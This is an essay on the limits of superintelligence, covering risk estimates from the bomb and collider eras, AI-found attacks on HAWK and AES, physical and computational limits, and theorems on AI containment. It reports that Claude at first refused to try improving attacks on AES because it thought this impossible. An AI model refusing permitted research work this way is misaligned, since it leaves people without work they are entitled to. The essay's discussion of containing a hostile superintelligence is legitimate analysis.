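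Long arguments also have more places to go wrong. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York turned on a new particle collider, physicists estimated the risk that it would create "strange matter", which might convert the earth into more of itself. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, but their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

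The physicists' argument did turn out to have a flaw. They had relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, yet the earth, the moon and the stars are still here. But if such collisions did destroy planets, anyone alive to think about it would be living on a planet that had survived, so the earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument five years after the collider started running. Their estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

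P(X | A unsound) matters because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. It is also the hardest number to estimate. It is roughly the probability you would give X if you had never heard the argument. For a perpetual-motion machine, 1 in 100 would be much too high, because so many people have tried and failed to build one.

The probability might be higher for a feat that a superintelligence wanted to achieve than for an accident such as a collider disaster, because a hostile superintelligence would look for mistakes in any argument that it could not escape or win. It could also try many feats. If any one of a thousand feats would be enough for it to win, and each independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being possible, the chance that at least one was possible would be about 1%. Real feats are not independent, since one mistake in our understanding of physics might mean that many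 of them were possible at once, and that would lower the figure.

A second argument can make a bound much more reliable. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, there is a 1 in a million chance that both are unsound. If X still has a 1 in 100 chance in that case, its overall probability drops to about 1 in 100 million.

Mangano and Steven Giddings combined arguments in this way when they studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a black hole that would swallow the earth. They first argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which current physics suggests would not happen. Even if that was wrong, cosmic rays would have made similar black holes inside very dense stars, and any that could destroy the earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that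 astronomers can still see. The last argument relies mostly on observation, so it might hold even if the theory behind the first two is wrong. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still wanted more work on the chance of error, since the earth was at stake.

### Two calculations by bomb physicists

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world.

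Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in a 1946 report that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. They compared the energy the reactions would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent. Wherever they were unsure of a number, they chose a value that would exaggerate the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react as readily as their size allowed.

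The air still lost energy faster than it gained it. The margin became uncomfortably small at extremely high temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could produce them. The calculations also showed that, even with a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, a further effect would drain energy from the hot air and stop the reaction.

In the abstract, part of which appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they concluded that no self-propagating reaction was likely to start. They were less confident at the end of the report, where they wrote that the air might conceivably burn in some less simple way, and that the complexity of their argument and the lack of good experiments made further work highly desirable. In effect, they acknowledged that their argument might be unsound.

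The Manhattan Project physicists were right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1979, two physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons.

The other calculation was for Castle Bravo, a bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, according to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026). Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers thought only the lighter one, lithium-6, would add to the explosion. But the lithium-7 also turned into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers knew the relevant physics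 but had left this reaction out of their model.

*Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for a US defence agency, reports that the scientists running the Castle Bravo test asked the bomb's designers for its largest possible yield. On 18 February the designers replied that it could be about 15 megatons. They did not expect this yield but advised the test staff to allow for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already based the safety distances for aircraft on an even higher figure. This account contradicts the usual story that the scientists had no idea what their bomb could do.

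The best estimate of 6 megatons was far too low, but the upper bound roughly held. Best estimates can also be too high. A few weeks later, another laboratory tested a bomb called Koon at the same atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 1 megaton and thought it would be at least 0.33 megatons, but it was 0.11 megatons.

The task force staff had a good upper limit for Bravo's yield but a bad forecast of where the fallout would land. About 665 islanders received too much radiation, and a Japanese fisherman died. At a briefing shortly before the test, the task force had concluded that no fallout should reach the nearest inhabited atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that it would have reached them even at the expected yield, because a smaller explosion would still have made an enormous cloud.

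The ignition calculation was the safer kind because it was an upper bound with a lot of room for error. If Konopinski and colleagues had been wrong about how readily nitrogen reacts, they would almost certainly have overestimated it. But overestimating the reactions you know about doesn't protect you from one you left out, as the Bravo designers left out lithium-7. Konopinski and colleagues did check some less obvious reactions, including those of hydrogen from steam if a bomb went off over the ocean. Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than nitrogen, and asks what other destructive possibilities are still "latent in nature".

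### When nobody can think of a way

The bomb physicists had calculations, but people who doubt that a superintelligence could do something often know only that they can't think of a way to do it.

Cryptographers know this mistake well. Schneier writes in *Schneier's Law* that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create a cipher that they themselves can't break. Charles Babbage made a similar remark in 1864. Schneier explains that the mistake is to treat your own failure to break the cipher as evidence that nobody else can.

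A reader's comment below his post quotes an example from Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, Zimmermann invented a scheme that he thought even the richest intelligence agency could not crack. Years later he found it in several textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise.

A failed search for a flaw is some evidence that there is none, but how strong that evidence is depends on the searcher's skill. Suppose a new cipher has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw. If its designer would notice such a flaw only one time in ten, the designer's failure to find one reduces the chance only to 47%. If years of attacks by experts would reveal it nine times in ten, their failure reduces the chance to 9%. But a better codebreaker might still find a flaw that the experts could not.

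This is roughly what happened to HAWK, a method for signing digital messages so the recipient can check who sent them. It was a candidate for a US standard that would remain secure against quantum computers. Its designers disguised a very regular grid of points in many dimensions, called a lattice. Anyone who could see through the disguise could forge signatures.

HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave it advice on managing the project.

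Others had already proved that a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they did not know whether an attacker could find it until Mythos did. For the smallest version of HAWK, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. The larger versions were still impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic announced the attack.

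HAWK is good evidence that experts can search for something important and miss it, but much weaker evidence that AI can find things people never would. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A person reached similar results in the week of the announcement, although Anthropic had sent its attack to the designers in June.

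The reviewers had not declared HAWK safe either. In May the US standards agency had asked for more analysis, and *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quoted a statement that HAWK's security assumptions were relatively novel and needed to be understood more fully.

People can also be wrong when they think they have found a way to do something. In June four researchers had published what looked like a far more powerful attack on HAWK. The attack relied on four unproved assumptions that they considered very plausible. Saarinen spent two days testing it with the help of AI models and found that one of the assumptions was wrong. The attack worked in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a miniature version of HAWK, but in none of 51 attempts when he doubled the size.

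AI systems also give up too early. Anthropic ran several copies of Mythos on HAWK, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. When a researcher asked Claude to improve the known attacks on AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data, it refused at first because it thought improvement was impossible. After some encouragement, Mythos found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best one known.

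But that attack works only on a weakened version of AES, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. Even then, the attacker would need the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impractical. Anthropic also reports that Mythos sped up attacks on several other well-known designs by less than a factor of ten. Claude was wrong that nobody could improve the attacks on AES, but there is still no known practical way to break the full cipher.

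Ciphers are also unusually easy to check, because designers publish the whole method and experts build careers on breaking it. Nobody has a complete specification of a government or an economy, so failing to think of a way a superintelligence could defeat one is weaker evidence than two years of failed attacks on HAWK.

### Whether it could justify any fear

A common objection is that the argument could justify being afraid of anything, because nobody can refute the claim that something unknown might be possible. Cegłowski complains that people who worry about AI multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, and that their claims cannot be tested by experiment. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so huge that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the wallet.

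A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 deaths on average. If you could get that figure for any imagined disaster just by saying that the arguments against it might be wrong, you could never do anything.

Ord and colleagues discussed this objection using the example of dropping a pencil. You can't prove that dropping it won't destroy the world. But nobody knows how it could, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. The same applies to undiscovered weapons, which might help either a superintelligence or the people defending against it. Someone who thinks the unknowns favour the superintelligence has to explain why, for example by arguing that it would be better at finding such weapons.

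*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues instead that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That may be true, but those probabilities must then be based on other evidence. Nobody can work out whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 50% from the fact that the upper limit of intelligence is unknown.

The argument can move people away from certainty. With the same chances of error as before, a probability of one in a billion becomes one in 100,000, but 10% stays at almost exactly 10%. The argument widens the range of outcomes that people should take seriously but doesn't establish how likely each one is.

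It also applies to pessimists. Suppose someone argues that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity with 99.99% probability. This argument may be unsound, because a superintelligence may have limits that nobody has thought of. If there is a 10% chance that it is unsound, and the odds would then be even, the probability of defeat falls to about 95%, and humanity's chance of surviving rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20.

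Like the router analogy, though, the argument from unknown limits doesn't help us choose between particular fears, which requires evidence about each one. In early 2026 nobody could prove that either HAWK or AES was safe from a cleverer codebreaker, so the argument applied equally to both. But HAWK used a new kind of mathematical problem and several attacks on it had nearly succeeded, while experts had tried and failed to break AES for a quarter of a century. Cryptographers therefore had good reason to think HAWK was more likely to be broken first.

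## Limits set by physical law

The most general upper bounds come from physics. If the currently accepted laws of physics are right, they hold for every agent, however intelligent.

Conservation of energy is the simplest example. Heating and evaporating the oceans would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules. Sunlight reaches the earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ joules per second, so a superintelligence that captured all of it would need almost 700 years to boil the oceans. This doesn't rule out using another source of energy, and the deuterium in seawater would release more than enough if anyone could fuse it.

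Killing everyone would take far less energy than boiling the oceans. A virus, for instance, gets its energy from the cells of the people it infects. We can therefore learn little from the energy limit about the catastrophes people worry about most.

The speed of light limits how quickly a large system can coordinate. A message takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the earth, and at least three minutes to reach Mars. The limit also matters inside a computer. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, point out that light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. A very fast computer must either be small or have parts that can work without waiting for each other.

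### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so that the memory no longer contains any trace of which it was. But the laws that govern particles never turn two different pasts into exactly the same present. The difference has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can produce is

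E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain uses roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Computing doesn't have to involve erasing, however. If you multiply 3 by 4 and keep only the 12, you have lost information, because 2 times 6 gives the same answer. If you keep the 3 as well, you can work out that the other number was 4. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer could do any calculation in reversible steps, so in principle there is no minimum amount of energy it must use. The intermediate results pile up in memory, but the machine can clear them by running the calculation backwards. It would still have to erase some bits to correct its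 errors.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, denies that the brain's 20-watt power use strictly limits what it can compute. But several experts he consulted thought a computer could match the brain with less than one arithmetic operation for each bit the brain erases.

Ordinary electronics uses much more energy to erase a bit than Landauer's limit requires. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports an experiment on silicon memory cells in which the researchers could count single electrons. The cells did not reach the limit even with effectively unlimited time for each erasure. Earlier experiments had confirmed the limit, but in systems that are not used to build computers, such as tiny particles suspended in liquid.

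### Lloyd's limit

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, looked for a limit on speed that would apply to a computer of any design. To carry out even the simplest operation, a physical system has to change from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had proved that a system with average energy E cannot do this in less than πħ/2E seconds, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The most operations it can perform per second is therefore

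2E / πħ

A kilogram of matter could supply at most mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, of energy. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses this figure to derive a limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer. Dividing the work among many processors would not raise the total, because each would get less energy and run more slowly.

Such a computer would have to turn all its matter into energy. Its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd likens to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting its errors would give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the sun does. Lloyd also calculated that a computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

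Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same formula to the visible universe and finds that it could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. By coincidence, 10¹²⁰ is also Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate of the number of possible chess games. A computer the size of the visible universe could barely have counted them all by now, yet the chess program Leela beats grandmasters while running on a home computer and starting the game a piece down. The limit rules out examining every possible game, but programs don't need to do that to play chess well.

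### How loose these limits are

Carlsmith thinks a computer with the right software could probably match the human brain at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and he finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. NVIDIA gives figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its current Rubin processors.

| System | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain (Carlsmith's range) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
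| 100-megawatt site with NVIDIA's Rubin chips | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Ideal 20-watt computer that erases 4 bits per operation | 2 × 10²¹ |
| 1 kg of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ |
| 1 kg of matter turned entirely into energy (Lloyd) | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

These figures don't all count the same thing. The first three rows count arithmetic, and NVIDIA's figure includes multiplications by zero that the chips skip. Lloyd's operations are as simple as flipping a bit. But these differences hardly matter because the gaps between the figures are so large. An ideal computer running on 20 watts, about what a brain uses, could do as much 4-bit arithmetic as a site that uses five million times as much power.

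The gap also depends on what you count as necessary. NVIDIA's site uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, enough to erase 17 million bits at Landauer's limit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) counts only the roughly 12 bits in each word or part of a word that a language model produces, and ignores the arithmetic behind it. On that count, today's hardware uses about 10¹⁹ times the minimum energy.

Engineers will run into practical limits long before either of these. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips can become at most about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023, partly because charging the wires between transistors takes a lot of energy. AI chips have been doubling in efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that rate they would reach the ceiling in about twenty years. The estimate deliberately excludes reversible designs, which a superintelligence might find a way to make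 practical.

Physical limits do rule out the most extreme versions of an intelligence explosion. In some models, capability A grows according to

dA/dt = kAʳ

where k is a constant. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. Capability might reach some upper limit first, or growth might slow because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Ord adds that such a model could still describe most of the growth well if the limit were many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

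We also can't work out what a mind could achieve from a limit on how much it can compute. Nobody knows what a mind could do with 10⁴⁰ operations a second, or how few it would need to outwit a government.

Genewein and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind report on superintelligence, put the laws of physics first in a list of six kinds of fundamental limit:

| Kind of limit | What it covers |
|---|---|
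| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, Landauer's limit, and the most computing and information that a piece of matter can support |
| Real time | Experiments on things like organisms and economies, which nobody can simulate precisely enough, take as long as they take |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are out of reach, and building the others takes time, energy and materials |
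| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction and control |
| Complexity theory | Some problems would take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case |
| Logic | No program can answer certain questions |

The list is less useful to sceptics than it looks because, according to Genewein and colleagues, it does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of two centuries ago. For example, curing ageing would not break any law in the first row, but that doesn't show whether any treatment would work.

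### Exploratory engineering

Physics can also supply lower bounds. In what the engineer Eric Drexler calls exploratory engineering, you use only well-tested physics to design a device that nobody can build yet. You leave wide margins for error and choose a design that is easy to analyse over one that might perform better. If the analysis is right, the device is possible, so a more advanced technology could do at least that much.

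Drexler's favourite precedent is space flight. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁)

where v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without. Reaching orbit takes about 9 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen can give an exhaust speed of about 4.5, so m₀/m₁ has to be about 7.4, which means that fuel must make up about 86% of the rocket. That is difficult but not absurd, and using several stages makes it easier. Tsiolkovsky could not have built such a rocket, and the first satellite went up 54 years later.

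Drexler applied the method to molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by guiding molecules into place one at a time. In his book *Nanosystems* (1992), he calculated that a factory of these machines could double its productive capacity in less than three hours. People who worry about superintelligence often mention this technology because it might let a machine that started with very little equipment quickly build much more.

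The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He reasoned that a machine would have to hold every nearby atom to control a chemical reaction, and there isn't room for that many "fingers". The fingers would also stick to the atoms they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that our cells already contain machines, called ribosomes, which build proteins by joining small molecules in a specified order.

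When Smalley and Drexler debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use. If they worked like ribosomes, Smalley argued, they would need water and could not make steel or silicon chips. If they didn't, he wanted to know what would replace the enzymes. Drexler replied that a machine could press reactive molecules together in the right position without enzymes or water. Smalley thought Drexler was living in a pretend world where atoms go wherever a computer program sends them.

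Smalley's argument about fingers fails as an upper bound because it covers only one design, which Drexler had not suggested. But Drexler's lower bound depends on his calculations being right, and nobody had tested the chemistry. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such machines would eventually be, and it recommended experiments. By then, researchers in Japan had used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms off a surface and put others back, but still nobody has built anything like Drexler's factory.

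Living things provide a much firmer lower bound on what physics allows. Bacteria are self-copying molecular machines that can double in number every twenty minutes in good conditions. People still disagree about how far a designer could improve on them.

### How firm the physics is

A physicist in 1850 didn't know that the speed of light is a universal limit or that nuclear energy exists. We might be just as wrong about what is possible. The best argument that we are in a better position comes from the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that the laws governing everyday matter are completely known.

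Carroll means the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity. It belongs to a class of theories that specify the range of energies and force strengths in which they should apply. He argues that once experiments have confirmed such a theory within some range, we can trust it throughout that range. Experiments have covered all the energies that matter in biology, chemistry and technology.

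Undiscovered particles or forces are unlikely to affect everyday objects, because any particle that interacted strongly enough with ordinary matter to do so should also appear when physicists smash ordinary particles together, as they have done for decades. Any particle they have missed must interact too weakly, need too much energy to make, or decay too quickly to affect a table or a brain. Dark matter, for instance, probably consists of something undiscovered, but it passes through us without any noticeable effect.

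The philosopher Kyle Stanford's "problem of unconceived alternatives" gives a reason to doubt such arguments. Scientists accept a theory because it does better than the rivals they have thought of. But the theory that later replaced it has repeatedly been one that nobody had thought of, even though it fitted the evidence of the day equally well. Stanford takes most of his examples from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. If scientists have kept missing good alternatives, they are probably missing some now.

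Physicists have been confident before that they knew most of the basic laws. In 1894 Albert Michelson said it seemed probable that most of the grand underlying principles of physics had been firmly established, and that future discoveries would lie in "the sixth place of decimals". Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896. Quantum theory and relativity followed within little more than a decade of Michelson's remark.

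Michelson's mistake is a good reason for caution, but he was in a different position from Carroll. In 1894 nobody could explain ordinary things such as why the sun shines, why a hot poker glows red or why each element has its own pattern of spectral lines. The well-known gaps in physics today concern dark matter, the first moments of the universe and the insides of black holes. Michelson also had no theory that he could use to work out where the theory itself would fail.

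The new theories mostly agreed with the old ones wherever people had tested them. Engineers still use Newton's laws to design bridges and steer spacecraft. The claims that failed in the years after 1894 were about cases nobody had examined, and some of those cases were close at hand, since uranium had been sitting in museum drawers for a century. Carroll tries to show that no such cases remain in everyday matter. His argument depends on whether quantum field theory, the framework behind the Standard Model, is right about what an undiscovered particle could do. Stanford would say that this framework, too, may have rivals nobody has thought of.

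Some limits are also more certain than others. Landauer's limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which has held through every change in physics since 1850, and physicists have tested the speed limit on signals constantly for a century. Lloyd's limits are less certain at the extremes. Lloyd says that calculating a computer's maximum memory exactly would require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has. That uncertainty matters less, because a limit 10²⁹ times beyond NVIDIA's whole site hardly constrains anyone.

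### New laws and new uses of old ones

Even if Carroll is right, people could be badly wrong about what is possible, because they can know the laws of physics without knowing what those laws allow, just as someone can know the rules of chess without knowing the best moves.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are an example from physics. By the 1930s physicists knew the laws that govern electrons in solids, and in 1957 they explained how the superconductors of the time worked. Many of them came to believe that no material could superconduct above about 30 kelvins. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that began to superconduct at about 35 kelvins, and within seven years others had found one that worked above 130. The laws of physics hadn't changed, and the supposed limit had applied only to the mechanism physicists understood. They still don't agree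 on how the ceramics work.

The router required both new physical laws and new ways to use them. A physicist in 1850 lacked Maxwell's theory and quantum mechanics. A physicist in 1935 had both and could in principle have used them to work out how a silicon chip behaves, but still could not have described one. If Carroll is right, we are more like the 1935 physicist. A superintelligence could then surprise us with new materials, medicines or weapons, but they would all obey laws we already know.

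Physical law makes some fears about superintelligence much less plausible than others. An engineered virus would break no known law, but a machine could send messages faster than light or run forever without fuel only if the known laws were wrong. People have tested the laws that rule out the fuel-free machine for centuries. Most things that physical law allows still can't be built with existing tools, so showing that something breaks no law is only a first step toward showing that it could be done.

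### The absence of visible aliens

Astronomy provides more evidence. Our galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so another civilisation could have built a superintelligence long before humans existed. If advanced technology makes it easy to spread between stars and use most of their light, we might expect to see the results. A civilisation that used a star's energy would have to release it as heat, which astronomers could detect as infrared light. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported that they had searched about 100,000 galaxies and found none where a civilisation was obviously using most of the starlight.

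Engineering on that scale may be impossible, even for a superintelligence, but there are many other explanations. Anders Sandberg, Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that, given how little we know about the origin of life, there is a substantial chance that we are alone in the visible universe. Civilisations might also die out early or prefer to stay at home. Sandberg and two other colleagues suggested that civilisations might be waiting for the universe to cool, because Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is lower at lower temperatures.

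Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that engineering on this scale is possible. If it is possible, you give an 80% chance that we would see nothing anyway, mostly because there may be nobody else out there. If it is impossible, we would certainly see nothing. After looking at an empty sky, your probability that it is possible should be

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

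A drop from 50% to 44% is small, and it concerns only the largest feats, such as enclosing stars. A superintelligence could defeat humanity without doing anything detectable from another galaxy.

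## Limits set by mathematics, proved and assumed

Mathematics is a good place to look for things that no superintelligence could ever do, because a valid proof can't later turn out to be wrong, as a law of nature might.

Games are the clearest examples. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that neither player can force a win at checkers. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the work took 18 years. Against their program, a superintelligence that kept to the rules could draw every game but never win, just as at tic-tac-toe. In Connect Four, the first player can always force a win, so a superintelligence moving second against a perfect player would lose every time.

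### Questions no program can always answer

Some questions about computer programs have no general method of solution. The most famous is whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish or go on forever. This is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that it is unsolvable.

Suppose someone had written a program called Halts that could always tell correctly whether a given program would finish on a given input. You could then write another program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Halts to check whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever Halts predicts it will do. Halts is wrong either way, so nobody can write a program that always correctly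 predicts whether other programs will finish.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied the halting problem to AI. They imagined a program, Harm, that could tell whether running any other program would harm people. For any program T, someone could write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T finishes, so Harm could tell whether any program finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist. They concluded that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay contained.

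But the proof shows only that no checker can be right about *every* program. A program that prints "hello" and stops is clearly harmless. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject all others. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, though it would reject some harmless programs.

People can sometimes settle individual cases of a problem that no general method can solve, as later work on an example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, out of all programs of a given size for a very simple imaginary computer. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016, about 40 programs of one size, with five internal states, still seemed to run forever, but no one had proved it. An online group made up mostly of amateurs settled every remaining case in 2024.

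Engineers already prove that some software, such as programs that schedule trains, is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues object that this works only for very restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. The halting problem doesn't show that people can't prove a useful superintelligence safe, but the practical difficulty is serious and they may never manage it. Fox (2024) similarly argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorems of Turing and his successors do not in general settle whether people can decide if a machine is contained or moral.

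The same theorems apply to the superintelligence. Fox thinks no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute something that Turing's idealised computer could not. A superintelligence that wanted to build a successor would therefore have no general way to check whether a program would share its goals. Like us, it could get around this by choosing a program simple enough to prove things about.

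### Problems that are easy to check

Many other problems are solvable in principle, but every known method takes too long. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. You can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the possible groups.

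Theorists call a method efficient if its running time on a problem of size n grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve efficiently, and NP is the class in which a program can efficiently check a proposed solution. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. An efficient method for any one of tens of thousands of problems, including the one about Facebook friends, would give an efficient method for all of them.

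Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in December 2026. A proof would have to show that every possible efficient method fails, including every neural network of reasonable size. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", and compares using language models on the problem to asking a crowd of cavemen to get to the moon. A reader of his post replied that people could once have said the same about the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Mathematicians eventually proved it, which required showing that no possible arrangement is denser. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, thinks a proof that P ≠ NP may be close.

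### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theorists can't yet prove that such problems are hard, so they often assume it and work out what follows. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of their most useful assumptions until AI refuted it in October 2026.

The hypothesis is about a problem called 3-SAT. Suppose you are deciding which of n people to invite to a wedding, and your relatives have given you a long list of conditions. Each condition can be met in up to three ways, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl". The problem is to determine whether any guest list meets them all. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, so trying each one quickly becomes hopeless as n grows. In August 2026 the web page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* listed the best guaranteed time as about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n).

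In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant δ greater than 0, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. If they were right, people might keep finding better methods, but the exponent would always grow at least in proportion to n.

Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, had long been a prominent sceptic, and told AFP in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he felt vindicated by the refutation. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of a stronger version of the hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it in the near future, and it stood for another ten years.

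OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October. People soon found simpler ones. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one of them, an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who did much of their exploring with ChatGPT.

Two made-up formulas illustrate how much the growth of the exponent can matter. With n = 10,000 possible guests, a method that takes 2^(n/10) steps would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, far more than Lloyd's figure of 10¹²⁰ operations for the whole visible universe. A method that takes 2^(√n) steps would need 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At one operation per step, the 100-megawatt NVIDIA site described earlier could finish in about twenty years.

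The real improvement is much smaller. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the number of steps in OpenAI's method grows roughly as

2^(c · n · log log n / √(log n))

where c is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) does eventually shrink towards zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks extremely slowly. If c were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the method would need about 2^10,240 steps for 10,000 guests, which is worse than trying every guest list. It would overtake the 1.307ⁿ method only at around 10¹⁶⁸ guests. The actual constant may be different, but Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems. Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody outside his field would notice any immediate consequences.

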